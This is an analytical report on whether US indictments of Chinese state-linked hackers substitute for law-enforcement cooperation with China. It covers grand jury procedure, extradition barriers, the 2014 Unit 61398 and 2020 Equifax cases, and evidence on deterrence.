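# US indictments of Chinese hackers as a substitute for law enforcement cooperation with China

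## What an indictment can and cannot do without extradition

An indictment is a formal criminal accusation that a US grand jury makes at a prosecutor's request. It opens a criminal case but does not prove guilt. Since 2014 the US Department of Justice has published indictments accusing people in China, including military officers, intelligence officers and private contractors, of breaking into American computer networks. China does not surrender its own nationals for trial abroad, and it has no extradition treaty with the United States.

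Few people charged in this way ever reach a US court. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, counted 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals over state-linked hacking and online influence operations, including seven cases against Chinese hackers. Police had arrested 6% of those charged. Nguyen (2022), in *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, calls charges against nationals of countries without an extradition treaty "bare" indictments. Whether a bare indictment can replace any of the cooperation between police in two friendly states depends on what an indictment legally is and what that cooperation would have provided.

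### Who hacks for the Chinese state

The defendants in the 2014 case were officers from one of the hacking units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service, works partly through provincial bureaus. Both also buy from private firms, whose employees, known as contract hackers, break into networks for a state agency. Some of them also steal for private profit.

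A recent example is a group that calls itself QTFY, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force. Court documents described in The Free Press Journal's *NASA, US Senate, Federal Reserve targeted by Chinese hackers in major cyberattack* list China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army among its paying customers. Lawfare notes that the Justice Department says the group has worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018. In *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismisses the US statement as lacking evidence.

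Contractors make it harder to establish who is responsible for a hack. Hinck and Maurer describe relationships ranging from a state assigning specific missions to a state merely tolerating what criminals do, and the hackers may be motivated by patriotism, money or the wish to stay out of prison. Naming the hacker therefore does not always show which agency, if any, ordered the hack.

### From investigation to arrest warrant

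A case usually starts with the FBI examining the victim's machines. Agents then serve warrants on US companies whose servers or email accounts the intruders used, so they can learn a good deal about a person in China without asking China. Prosecutors take the evidence to a grand jury. Rule 6 of the federal *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (govinfo, 2023) sets the jury's size at 16 to 23 members, at least 12 of whom must agree to indict. Besides the jurors, only prosecutors, the witness being questioned, an interpreter and someone to record the session may be in the room, which excludes the accused and the defence lawyer.

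Grand jurors decide whether there is probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that the accused committed the crime. A trial jury also hears the defense and must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. An indictment is therefore much weaker than a verdict, though it carries more weight than a press statement. Hinck and Maurer stress that prosecutors must be ready to prove the charge in open court, which often rules out intelligence material because a judge may not admit it or its use would expose a source. It is debatable how much this requirement matters when nobody expects a trial, but prosecutors can't dismiss the possibility entirely, since a defendant may one day travel to a country that would hand them over to the United States.

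The magistrate judge who receives the indictment may seal it until the defendant is in custody or on release awaiting trial. While it is sealed, nobody may reveal that it exists, except as needed to issue or carry out a warrant or summons. Sealing makes an arrest more likely, because a defendant who does not know about the charge may travel abroad. Prosecutors can later have the indictment unsealed for purposes that depend on publicity, but this also alerts the defendant to the risk of traveling.

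Although grand jury evidence is secret, Rule 6 lets officials share evidence involving foreign intelligence with US security agencies. They may also give foreign officials evidence of spying by a foreign power, in order to prevent or respond to it.

After an indictment, the court can issue an arrest warrant, which US officers can execute on US soil. Anywhere else they need the local police, whose help depends on that country's law and its treaties with the United States.

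### The charges

Four federal crimes, all in Title 18 of the US Code, cover most of what prosecutors allege against foreign hackers.

| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud (section 1030) | Access to a computer without authorisation, with information taken or damage done | 1 to 10 years for most first offences | Covers foreign computers whose use affects US commerce or communications |
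| Wire fraud (section 1343) | A scheme to get money or property by deception, using interstate or international electronic communications | 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank | No clause on conduct abroad; prosecutors rely on communications that passed through the United States |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Taking a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years | Covers foreigners abroad if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States |
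| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Taking a trade secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years | Same as for theft of trade secrets |

Computer fraud is the simplest to prove, since it does not matter who benefited or whether the data were secret. For the two trade secret crimes, prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that it has economic value because others do not know it. The two crimes differ in who benefits. Theft of trade secrets covers, for example, an employee who takes designs to a rival firm. For economic espionage, prosecutors must tie the theft to a foreign government or its "instrumentality", which can be a company if the government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Economic espionage does not require economic gain.

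The state link is often the hardest thing to prove with evidence that can be used in court. Prosecutors who doubt they can prove it may charge the lesser crime, or computer fraud alone. Hinck and Maurer point out that prosecutors can also choose whether to allege state sponsorship when the hackers are contractors, which lets them raise or lower diplomatic tension. So the absence of an economic espionage count is weak evidence that investigators saw no government behind a theft.

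All four statutes can apply to someone who has never left Chengdu, at least where the intrusion ran through computers or networks in the United States. But a state's power to apply its law to conduct abroad does not include the power to enforce it there, so US agents have no authority to arrest anyone in China.

### Why the case stops in China

Extradition to and from the United States rests on treaties. The Congressional Research Service counts more than a hundred partner countries and lists China among those without a treaty. (Hong Kong had a separate agreement from 1998, which Washington suspended in 2020.)

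The missing treaty is the smaller obstacle, because the two governments could write one if they wanted to. Even without a treaty, the *Extradition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2000) allows surrender if the requesting state promises to do the same in return. The United States would struggle to make that promise, because its own law lets it surrender people without a treaty only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when foreigners are accused of violence against Americans abroad.

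An extradition treaty would not bring US prosecutors the hackers. Article 8 of China's extradition law requires the authorities to reject any request for a Chinese national, and the Congressional Research Service lists a fugitive's nationality among the common grounds for refusal in extradition treaties generally. Article 3 adds that extradition may not impair China's sovereignty, security or public interests, so both articles would protect a serving intelligence officer.

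Countries that refuse to extradite their nationals can try them at home, and Chinese law provides for this. Prosecutors who receive an extradition request may decide that the case belongs in a Chinese court. This is a real alternative for an ordinary fraudster, but if someone broke into a network on a ministry's orders, the Chinese state would have to prosecute them for an operation it had ordered itself.

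Rule 43 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also bars a US court from starting a trial without the defendant. The Supreme Court enforced this strictly in *Crosby v. United States* (1993). Michael Crosby, accused of mail fraud, attended his pretrial hearings but disappeared before the trial. The district court tried him in his absence, the jury found him guilty, and the court sentenced him to 20 years after his arrest. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices reasoned that a defendant who flees during a trial must know it can continue, while one who was never there may not have knowingly given up the right to attend.

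The Supreme Court left open whether the Constitution also forbids trials in absentia, so the bar rests on a procedural rule that could in principle change. Changing it would bring only a modest gain, because China's extradition law bars requests based on a judgment in absentia unless the requesting state offers a retrial, and China would still refuse to extradite its own nationals.

Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 43* sets out the exceptions to Rule 43, one of which lets a company stand trial through its lawyer. A Chinese firm that sends counsel to answer a US summons can therefore face a full trial while its engineers stay in China.

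An indictment does not expire while the defendant remains in China. For most federal crimes, prosecutors have five years to obtain an indictment, but once they do, the arrest can come much later. The five-year period also stops running for anyone fleeing from justice. Courts can still dismiss a charge if officials neglect to pursue the defendant. In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court threw out a drug case because officials had negligently failed, for years, to look for a man who was living openly in the United States. A hacker who knows of the charge and stays in China would have little basis for the same complaint. A contractor indicted at 25 may have to consider the charge before any trip abroad for decades.

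### What cooperation would supply

The United States and China have agreed to help each other gather evidence for criminal cases. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000), signed in Beijing, provides for broad cooperation on paper. If the FBI traced an intrusion to an office in Shanghai, the US attorney general's office could send a written request to China's Ministry of Justice. Chinese authorities would then try to locate and identify the people involved, search the premises and seize the computers. They could also compel witnesses to testify, with Americans present and asking questions, and help confiscate the proceeds of the crime and the equipment used in it. Article 6 commits the country receiving a request to do everything in its power to carry it out.

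Article 3 weakens much of this by letting either side refuse a request that would prejudice its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". Either side may also refuse requests that concern political offences or conduct its own law does not punish. The exception for purely military offences probably matters less, because such clauses usually cover crimes like desertion, and hacking a steel company is a crime for civilians too. The refusing side must first consult the other and then give its reasons, so a refusal at least leaves some record. Sharing government files that are not public is always discretionary.

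Even full compliance with the agreement would give US prosecutors strong evidence but no way to bring the defendant to court. China does not have to serve a document summoning someone to appear as the accused. Witnesses may decline an invitation to the United States without penalty, and prisoners travel to give evidence only if they consent.

The United States and China still cooperate on other crimes. According to The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel met China's minister of public security in Beijing on 24 July 2026. Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026) lists that year's results: joint drug cases, a raid on online fraud operations in Dubai with 276 arrests, two suspects handed to China, and one American fugitive returned to the United States. The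 list does not include state hacking. The two governments cooperate when both want the offender caught, which suggests that state hacking is absent more because their interests differ than because they lack formal agreements.

### Six functions

A fully cooperative China, one willing to go beyond the 2000 agreement, would help with six things:

1. Identify the responsible, by matching an internet address or an alias to a person and an employer.
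2. Obtain evidence that a court will accept, such as seized computers and sworn testimony.
3. Arrest the accused.
4. Try and punish them, in either country.
5. Stop the activity, by shutting down servers and the firms behind them.
6. Recover what the hackers took, or delete it.

The claim that indictments substitute for cooperation combines six separate claims, some of which may be true even if others are false. The first two are unusual because prosecutors must identify a suspect and collect evidence before a grand jury can vote. An indictment therefore shows that they did this without China's help, but it does not help them do it. The third and fourth depend on where the defendant goes. The fifth can come about through disruption or deterrence, which are easily confused. Disruption makes an operation harder to continue, for instance by seizing its servers, even if no one involved is discouraged.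 Deterrence occurs when the state or individual decides not to act because they expect the harm to themselves to exceed the benefit.

Hinck and Maurer (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, also arrive at six purposes, but they start from what charges can achieve. They list attribution (publicly stating who carried out an intrusion and for whom), disruption, coordination with other US measures such as sanctions, redress for victims and credit for defenders, pressure on states, and support for international norms. Several of these have no counterpart in ordinary police work, so an indictment could serve them well and still be a poor substitute for cooperation from Chinese police.

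The sixth function is missing from their list, which is reasonable for most stolen data, since designs and price lists become outdated. Model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, are a harder case. Whoever has the file can run the model without its developer. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so there is nothing to give back. Only deleting every copy would undo the theft, and if the copies are in China, only the Chinese authorities could delete them or check that they had been deleted.

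## Indictment as public attribution: the 2014 case against PLA Unit 61398

Of the six functions, identifying those responsible depends least on having the defendant in custody. In *Attribution by Indictment*, the international lawyer Keitner uses the title phrase for the US practice of announcing who was behind an intrusion, and which state they worked for, by charging them with a crime. Keitner counted more than a dozen such indictments by early 2019, ten of them from 2018. They implicated China, Iran, Russia and North Korea.

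Governments and companies also attribute intrusions without indictments. A minister can announce that a foreign state was responsible. No general rule sets how much proof this requires, and intelligence agencies may state how confident they are in such judgements. A security firm can publish what it found on its customers' machines, but it has no power to search anyone else's. Prosecutors state their allegations as fact in an indictment, so it reads much like a verdict, but no defence lawyer has yet had the chance to challenge the evidence.

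### Five officers, six victims

A grand jury in western Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers on 1 May 2014, and the Justice Department unsealed the charges on 19 May. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage* described them as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), names Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui, all of Unit 61398, a signals intelligence unit in Shanghai. Prosecutors alleged that Wang, Sun and Wen broke into networks and that Huang and Gu managed the internet domains the others used. They attached a photograph of each defendant to the indictment, and the Justice Department printed the photographs on "wanted" posters.

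The intrusions usually began with spearphishing, meaning an email made to look as if it came from someone the recipient trusts. One went to about 20 employees of US Steel under their chief executive's name. Clicking on the link installed a back door, which sent short signals to a domain the hackers controlled. The hackers worked through hijacked computers in the United States to hide their location, but at one domain provider they typically switched their domains on when the business day began in Shanghai, switched them off at lunch and in the evening, and left them off at weekends.

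| Victim | Who broke in, and when | What they took | The victim's dealings with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear plants) | Sun, May 2010 to January 2011 | Designs for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing; emails of senior managers, including the chief executive | Building four plants for a state-owned company and negotiating over more |
| SolarWorld (solar panels) | Wen and an unidentified accomplice, May to September 2012 | Thousands of emails and files on cash flow, costs, production and legal strategy | Lead petitioner in a US trade case against Chinese manufacturers |
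| US Steel | Sun and Wang, February 2010 | Names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers | Trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
| Allegheny Technologies (specialty metals) | Wen, April 2012 | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees | Joint venture with a state-owned steelmaker, and a trade dispute with the same firm |
| United Steelworkers (trade union) | Wen, January and March 2012 | Emails of six senior staff about trade strategy | Public campaigns against Chinese trade practices |
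| Alcoa (aluminium) | Sun sent the bait in February 2008; unidentified people took the emails in June | 2,907 emails and about 863 attachments | Buying into a foreign mining company with a state-owned partner |

Some of the stolen material would help a competitor. A rival could use the pipe designs to build a similar plant without paying for that part of the research. SolarWorld's cash flow spreadsheets would show how long the company could survive a price war, and its production costs would show where to undercut it. Its lawyers' papers included answers to the US Commerce Department that the Chinese side had no right to see. The union's emails disclosed a decision, not yet public, to let certain tariffs on Chinese companies lapse. The lists of computers and passwords had no commercial value of their own but would make further theft easier.

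Each defendant faces all 31 counts. One is for conspiracy, eight are for unauthorised access, 14 for damaging computers and six for aggravated identity theft. Only the last two, for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, concern trade secrets, and both are based on a single compressed file of Westinghouse pipe designs. SolarWorld and Alcoa appear only in the conspiracy count, probably because SolarWorld's hacked subsidiaries were in Oregon and California, outside the Pennsylvania prosecutors' district, and the Alcoa intrusion was more than five years old.

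The indictment is weakest in connecting the stolen files to Chinese companies. Prosecutors allege that a state-owned steelmaker hired Unit 61398, and that the unit assigned Huang to build the company a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry, including American firms. The allegation is striking because it makes an army unit a paid supplier to a business. But prosecutors do not allege that any particular stolen file reached any particular company. The indictment describes what a competitor could have done with the material, and the timing of the thefts suggests, but does not prove, that there was a commercial customer.

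### What Mandiant had already shown

The American security firm Mandiant had publicly accused the same unit of hacking fifteen months earlier. *APT1* (2013) traced intrusions at 141 organisations in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States, to one group. Mandiant watched the intruders log in to their own servers 1,905 times. In more than 97% of those sessions, they used Shanghai internet addresses and systems set to simplified Chinese. Unit 61398 was in the same part of Shanghai, recruited English speakers trained in network operations, and had a special fibre-optic line from the state telecoms company. Mandiant concluded that the group was the unit, but conceded "one other unlikely possibility", that a secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

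According to *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (McWhorter, 2013), the firm published its findings, despite losing some of its ability to track the group, because without a solid link to China observers could always dismiss the intrusions as uncoordinated or merely criminal.

Mandiant had even identified Wang Dong. Someone using the name UglyGorilla asked on a Chinese military web forum in 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". Someone later registered one of the group's domains with an email address in the same name, and a user called uglygorilla gave Wang Dong as their real name on a Chinese software site. Mandiant also described two hackers nicknamed DOTA and SuperHard, but the indictment lists neither name as an alias.

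The indictment named four officers Mandiant had not, supplied photographs of all five defendants, and identified the victims, which Mandiant had kept anonymous. It also matched each intrusion to a board meeting or trade ruling around the same time, and alleged that a Chinese state-owned company had hired the unit to build a database of corporate intelligence. Mandiant had admitted that it had no direct evidence of who received the stolen data. The indictment offers some evidence on that question but does not settle it.

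Mandiant's report provides stronger technical evidence than the indictment. The firm released more than 3,000 indicators, such as domain names and fingerprints of malicious files, which other defenders could check against their own records. The indictment gives a fuller account of what happened. Keitner quotes the scholars Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, who found it "exceptionally detailed" but thin on technical evidence for the attribution.

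The group did not stop outright after Mandiant named it. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators changed the registration details of several domains on 20 February 2013, the day after Mandiant published its report, and that one conspirator was setting up a new malicious domain in April 2014.

### Spying for the state and stealing for companies

The United States also hacks foreign networks, but its officials argued that this case was different because the hacking was for commercial advantage. Lawfare reported that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, maintained that American agencies do not steal foreign companies' trade secrets for US firms or pass intelligence to those firms to make them more competitive. On this view, a state may spy on a foreign company to learn about a weapons programme or a sanctions breach, but may not give the company's designs to a rival.

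The line suited Washington because it condemns what China was doing to American industry and leaves most of what American agencies do untouched. US criminal law has a similar asymmetry. The Diplomat (2015) noted that the trade secret statutes exempt otherwise lawful activity by US government bodies, which the Justice Department did not mention when it announced the charges. Goldsmith (2014), in *Why Did DOJ Indict the Chinese Military Officers?*, called the distinction self-serving and doubted that many other countries accepted it. Xi Jinping did accept it on paper, in a 2015 joint commitment with Barack Obama.

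The 2014 case was a less clear example of forbidden commercial spying than the official speeches implied. In emptywheel's *The Real Story Behind 2014 Indictment of Chinese Hackers*, the journalist Marcy Wheeler complains that reporters keep describing it as a case about stolen intellectual property. The counts support Wheeler's complaint, since only one file is charged as a trade secret. Four of the six victims were in trade disputes with China, and governments routinely want to know what the other side in such a dispute is planning. Goldsmith, citing Wheeler, thought this part of the indictment sounded a lot like what the United States does itself. The Westinghouse designs and SolarWorld's cost data are good examples of what Washington wanted to outlaw, but the union's emails are a poor one because a union doesn't compete in the steel market.

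### The Equifax case

A second case against PLA officers made the distinction harder to maintain. In January 2020 a grand jury in Atlanta indicted four members of the PLA's 54th Research Institute over the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020), they got in through a flaw in the software behind the company's online complaints page. The software's maker had announced the flaw two months before, but Equifax had not patched it. The hackers ran about 9,000 database queries and took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 145 million Americans.

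Data like that is useful to a spy agency, which can look for officials in debt or check a traveller's cover story. Its value to a Chinese company is much less obvious. Prosecutors still charged economic espionage, treating the compiled data and the design of the databases as Equifax's trade secrets. They named China and the PLA as the intended beneficiaries and did not mention a competitor. The statute allows this because it requires only that a foreign government stood to benefit. The theft therefore fits the legal definition of economic espionage better than it fits the kind of commercial spying the US opposes.

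William Barr said in *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members of China's Military* that the United States does not normally charge foreign soldiers or intelligence officers for work done abroad. He listed stealing intellectual property for the private sector, bank robbery and election interference as exceptions, and added the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data. He acknowledged, however, that the Equifax data could help China choose intelligence targets.

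Williams, in *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, was not persuaded that the Equifax hack breached any standard the United States had embraced. Williams recalled that after an earlier Chinese theft of background files on 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" and that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. His remark makes it hard for the United States to tell other countries that such theft is out of bounds. This does not bear on whether the PLA officers did it, but an indictment can identify the right culprits without showing that they broke a shared rule.

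Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, interprets the two PLA cases as having different purposes. In Bund's view, the 2014 charges were aimed at China's leaders and began a campaign to establish a line against commercial espionage, later backed by the threat of sanctions, while the 2020 charges had a wider audience that included other hostile states, allied governments and companies that might be hacked next. In the 2020 case, the Justice Department made a point of describing how the hackers had hidden behind about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped their logs daily. Bund calls this an "attribute because we can" message, in which demonstrating skill matters in itself. This interpretation fits the awkwardness over Equifax, though Bund warns that addressing so many audiences can muddle the signal.

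### Why an indictment might be more believable than a statement

Bund and Keitner both think that charges carry more weight than an ordinary accusation. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. An indictment names people. "China hacked a union" is vague enough to survive almost any correction, whereas "Wen Xinyu stole emails from six union officials on 31 January 2012" could be wrong in several specific ways.
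2. It describes acts, with dates, machines and domains that the victims can compare with their own records.
3. Prosecutors must be ready to prove it. Keitner cites the Justice Department's manual, under which they may bring charges only if they believe that admissible evidence will probably be enough to win a conviction and keep it on appeal. John Demers, who headed the department's national security division, described the test as persuading twelve people unfamiliar with the subject, using nothing classified.
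4. A government that exposes itself to correction in this way is less likely to be guessing or bluffing.

Some evidence suggests that audiences respond as the argument predicts. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many commentators doubted it and offered their own theories. Keitner writes that charges against a named North Korean programmer in 2018 ended those doubts. Bund cites the December 2018 indictment of two Chinese hackers, after which at least 13 other governments issued supporting statements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States also shares intelligence with allies privately, and it is difficult to know whether that or the indictment persuaded them.

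The second step is sound for victims but much less so for everyone else, because a newspaper reader can't inspect US Steel's server logs. A detailed story also feels true whether or not anyone has checked it. The records that would show who was at which keyboard are in China.

### Can anyone hold the prosecutors to it?

A sceptic could argue that the grand jury's vote adds little to what the prosecutors already believed, because probable cause is such a low bar. Most of the indictment's credibility then has to come from the stricter standard in the Justice Department's manual, which the department applies to itself. No outsider sees the evidence unless the case moves forward.

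Because the defendants were in Shanghai, the 2014 indictment did not lead to a trial. Three days after it was announced, John Carlin defended the new approach by comparing it to counterterrorism. In the Brookings (2014) transcript, he pointed to the recent convictions of Abu Hamza al-Masri and Osama bin Laden's son-in-law, which had taken perhaps a decade or more. But the United States had both men in custody before juries convicted them, and it did not have the Chinese officers. Carlin's successor, John Demers, was more candid in 2019 about a similar case against Russian officers. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he would be "surprised" to see them extradited and that the purpose of such an indictment was to educate the public. According to Axios' *DOJ official outlines to "60 Minutes" 2016 Russian interference case* (2019), Demers also insisted that the department could prove the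 case beyond a reasonable doubt, though no trial was expected.

A court later examined evidence about the methods of one of those Russian officers, Ivan Ermakov, in a trial over a different crime. emptywheel's *How the Government Proved Their Case against John Podesta's Hacker* (2023) describes the Boston trial of Vladislav Klyushin, who traded shares on company filings stolen before publication. Prosecutors argued that Ermakov had done the hacking. Their evidence included an internet address that had delivered updates to his iTunes account shortly before someone used the same address to steal filings. The jury convicted Klyushin of hacking as well as illegal trading. The earlier indictment relied on the same kind of evidence, so the verdict is a reason to think that such evidence can survive a trial. It doesn't prove the earlier charges, still less those against Unit 61398, and Ermakov was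 not there to dispute the evidence.

Goldsmith's objection is harder to answer. The day after the 2014 announcement, he wrote that it would be "hugely difficult" to prove the charges at trial without revealing a good deal about how the United States spies on the Chinese government. If he is right, prosecutors faced with a defendant might drop charges to protect a source, and their readiness to prove the case would be partly for show. Demers's later assurance about unclassified evidence responds directly to this objection, but it comes from the side making the accusation. CyberScoop noted that the resources available for such cases range from human sources abroad to the National Security Agency's hacking.

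Mandiant's report weakens the objection somewhat, because the firm identified the same unit, and Wang Dong, using only unclassified material. Prosecutors could presumably prove much of the technical story with the same kind of evidence and records from American domain providers. The objection applies more strongly to allegations based on information Mandiant did not have, such as Huang's work assignments inside the unit. These allegations tie the hacking most closely to a Chinese company, so the most informative parts of the indictment are probably also the hardest to defend in open court.

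### What the practice means in international law

The indictment charges the officers under US law and does not charge China. Keitner nonetheless sees these cases as an attempt to use domestic criminal law to define how states should behave, and the officials announcing the charges talk about what responsible nations accept. Some critics think it excessive to establish which individual pressed the enter key when the aim is to hold a state responsible. Keitner answers that criminal law requires it, and that identifying the person can also substantiate the link to the state. That link is direct for serving officers, because international law treats the acts of a country's armed forces as acts of the country. It is harder to establish for a contractor.

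Keitner doubts that domestic law can do much to control foreign states, or that public shaming moves the four governments concerned. China denies the hacking and does not argue that it would have been lawful, so the American rule has no open challenger, but China hasn't committed to anything either. Keitner notes that binding rules for cyberspace have proved elusive. The most important audience may be the American public and US allies. When allied governments endorse an attribution, they also endorse the standard behind it, and their investigators get used to sharing evidence. Barr credited other countries with helping to secure evidence abroad in the Equifax case. Keitner suspects that this cooperation among like-minded countries may be the most tangible benefit of the indictments.

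## Whether indictments deter the Chinese state

Officials wanted the charges against Unit 61398 to reduce Chinese hacking as well as expose it. The five officers presumably had little say in what their unit stole. Their commanders and, ultimately, Xi Jinping made those decisions, and none of them faced charges. For an indictment of subordinates to change what their leaders do, four things have to be true:

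1. China's leaders dislike public exposure of their hacking, at least when detailed evidence backs it.
2. They take charges as a sign that costlier penalties, such as sanctions, may follow.
3. They can make the hackers stop.
4. The embarrassment and the expected penalties together outweigh what the hacking is worth.

Chinese leaders have reason to stop a hacking operation when the harm from exposure, plus the harm from sanctions weighted by the chance that they follow, exceeds the value of the hacking. That value varies by operation, so charges could end an officer's side business in stolen price lists without stopping a campaign against aerospace firms.

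Strong public evidence upsets Chinese officials a good deal, according to James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, in Government Technology's *Are Indictments Against Chinese Military Spying Effective?* (2015). Private evidence seems to have had less effect. Keitner recounts that two senior US officials had earlier confronted their counterparts in Beijing with proof that the PLA was hacking American companies, and the hacking continued. Wittes (2015), in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*, came to think the charges might have worked, but was "honestly not sure why" they bothered Chinese officials.

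### The 2015 commitment

The main evidence that charges can influence Beijing is a promise Xi made sixteen months after the charges. Washington had added pressure in the meantime, as shown by a timeline in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report from FireEye, the security company that by then owned Mandiant. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people behind serious hacking. By September, newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit to Washington, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

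On 25 September 2015 the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015).

The promise covers only theft by computer, so recruiting an employee to carry out the files does not break it. It also applies only if a government commits the theft or knowingly supports it, which leaves room to argue about hackers whom officials merely tolerate. The purpose of the theft matters most, because the promise adopts the American distinction between stealing for companies, which it bans, and spying for the state. FireEye warned that files on subjects such as navigation could serve either purpose, and that an outsider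 often can't tell which without seeing how the thief used them.

The text does not provide for inspections or penalties. The two governments agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year, with the MSS among the Chinese participants, and to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime. At the joint news conference, Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The G20 countries endorsed the same rule later that year.

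David Hickton, the US attorney whose office brought the 2014 case, credits the indictment with leading to the agreement, according to The CyberWire. Hickton has a stake in that account, and the timing suggests that the prospect of sanctions was a more direct cause. The charges had been public for well over a year when China made the agreement, but reports of sanctions had been public for only a few weeks. Bund describes the two as parts of one campaign, in which the United States made the threat of further penalties credible and then offered China a way to avoid them. That seems right, but it makes the agreement poor evidence of what charges achieve alone.

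### FireEye's count of intrusions

The amount of hacking is more important evidence than a promise to stop, since the hacking could continue anyway. FireEye's analysts found 262 successful remote break-ins in their records between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that they suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were on networks in the United States and 80 were on networks in 25 other countries.

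FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly Chinese intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Researchers were tracking 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. From September 2015 to June 2016, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. The 2014 charges could have, because the count was still above 70 in the month before the Justice Department announced them. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

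The count has several weaknesses:

- FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks. It considered the picture reasonably representative but acknowledged that its coverage varied by region.
- The monthly chart shows "active" compromises, so one long break-in probably appears in several months. Faster detection would then lower the count even if hackers broke in just as often.
- Victims often discover a break-in months or years later. As emptywheel pointed out, the most recent figures might rise as more companies called FireEye in.
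- The analysts followed groups they already knew. A new group, or an old one with new tools, would be missing until someone identified it.
- The totals do not separate theft for companies from ordinary spying, and only the first breaks the 2015 commitment.

FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking. The company cut its revenue forecast in the summer of 2016, partly because each break-in took less work to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016). Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions. Their agreement is further evidence because they have sources that a security company lacks. The decline in detected break-ins was probably real, at least among the groups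 FireEye knew.

### Competing explanations for the fall

FireEye itself credited a mixture of causes. Lining up their dates with the decline helps to separate them.

| Possible cause | When it began | Fit with a decline from mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's anti-corruption campaign | January 2013 | Early, but its effects could have built up over time |
| Mandiant's exposure of Unit 61398 | February 2013 | Too early to explain the timing alone |
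| Xi's central control of internet security policy | February 2014 | Close |
| Charges against the five officers | May 2014 | Very close |
| Threat of sanctions | April to September 2015 | Too late to start the decline; could have deepened it |
| Reorganisation of the PLA | December 2015 | Too late to start it, unless units acted in advance |

Timing alone doesn't show that the charges deterred China, but some reporting describes how they could have. Wittes quotes a Washington Post article in which current and former US officials said that the PLA began dismantling its economic espionage apparatus in the months after the indictment. PLA leaders reportedly reviewed the military's hacking with Xi's approval, cracked down on officers who sold stolen information to companies on the side, and tried to stop collection that did not serve national security. The officials were anonymous, and they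 were hardly neutral because their government had brought the charges.

The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, suggests that senior Chinese leaders may not have known how much hacking was going on or how easily foreigners could detect it. If so, the indictment would have worked partly because Xi learned from it what his own officers were doing. He was already trying to stop soldiers moonlighting, so he would have had reason to act even if he cared nothing for American opinion. The anti-corruption campaign and the indictment would then be partly the same explanation. The effect would also be hard to repeat, since he could be surprised by this only once.

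The shift of work to the MSS is a different kind of explanation because it could lower the count without reducing the amount stolen. *China's spies for hire*, by Mozur and Buckley, reports that Xi moved responsibility for hacking from the PLA to the MSS after a series of sloppy attacks and the military reorganisation. In late 2015, the Washington Post's sources believed the MSS was still conducting significant commercial espionage. Early the next year, the Christian Science Monitor reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen civilian agencies target foreign healthcare and technology firms for China's economic benefit. The Strategist concluded that the threat had been "transformed, not diminished".

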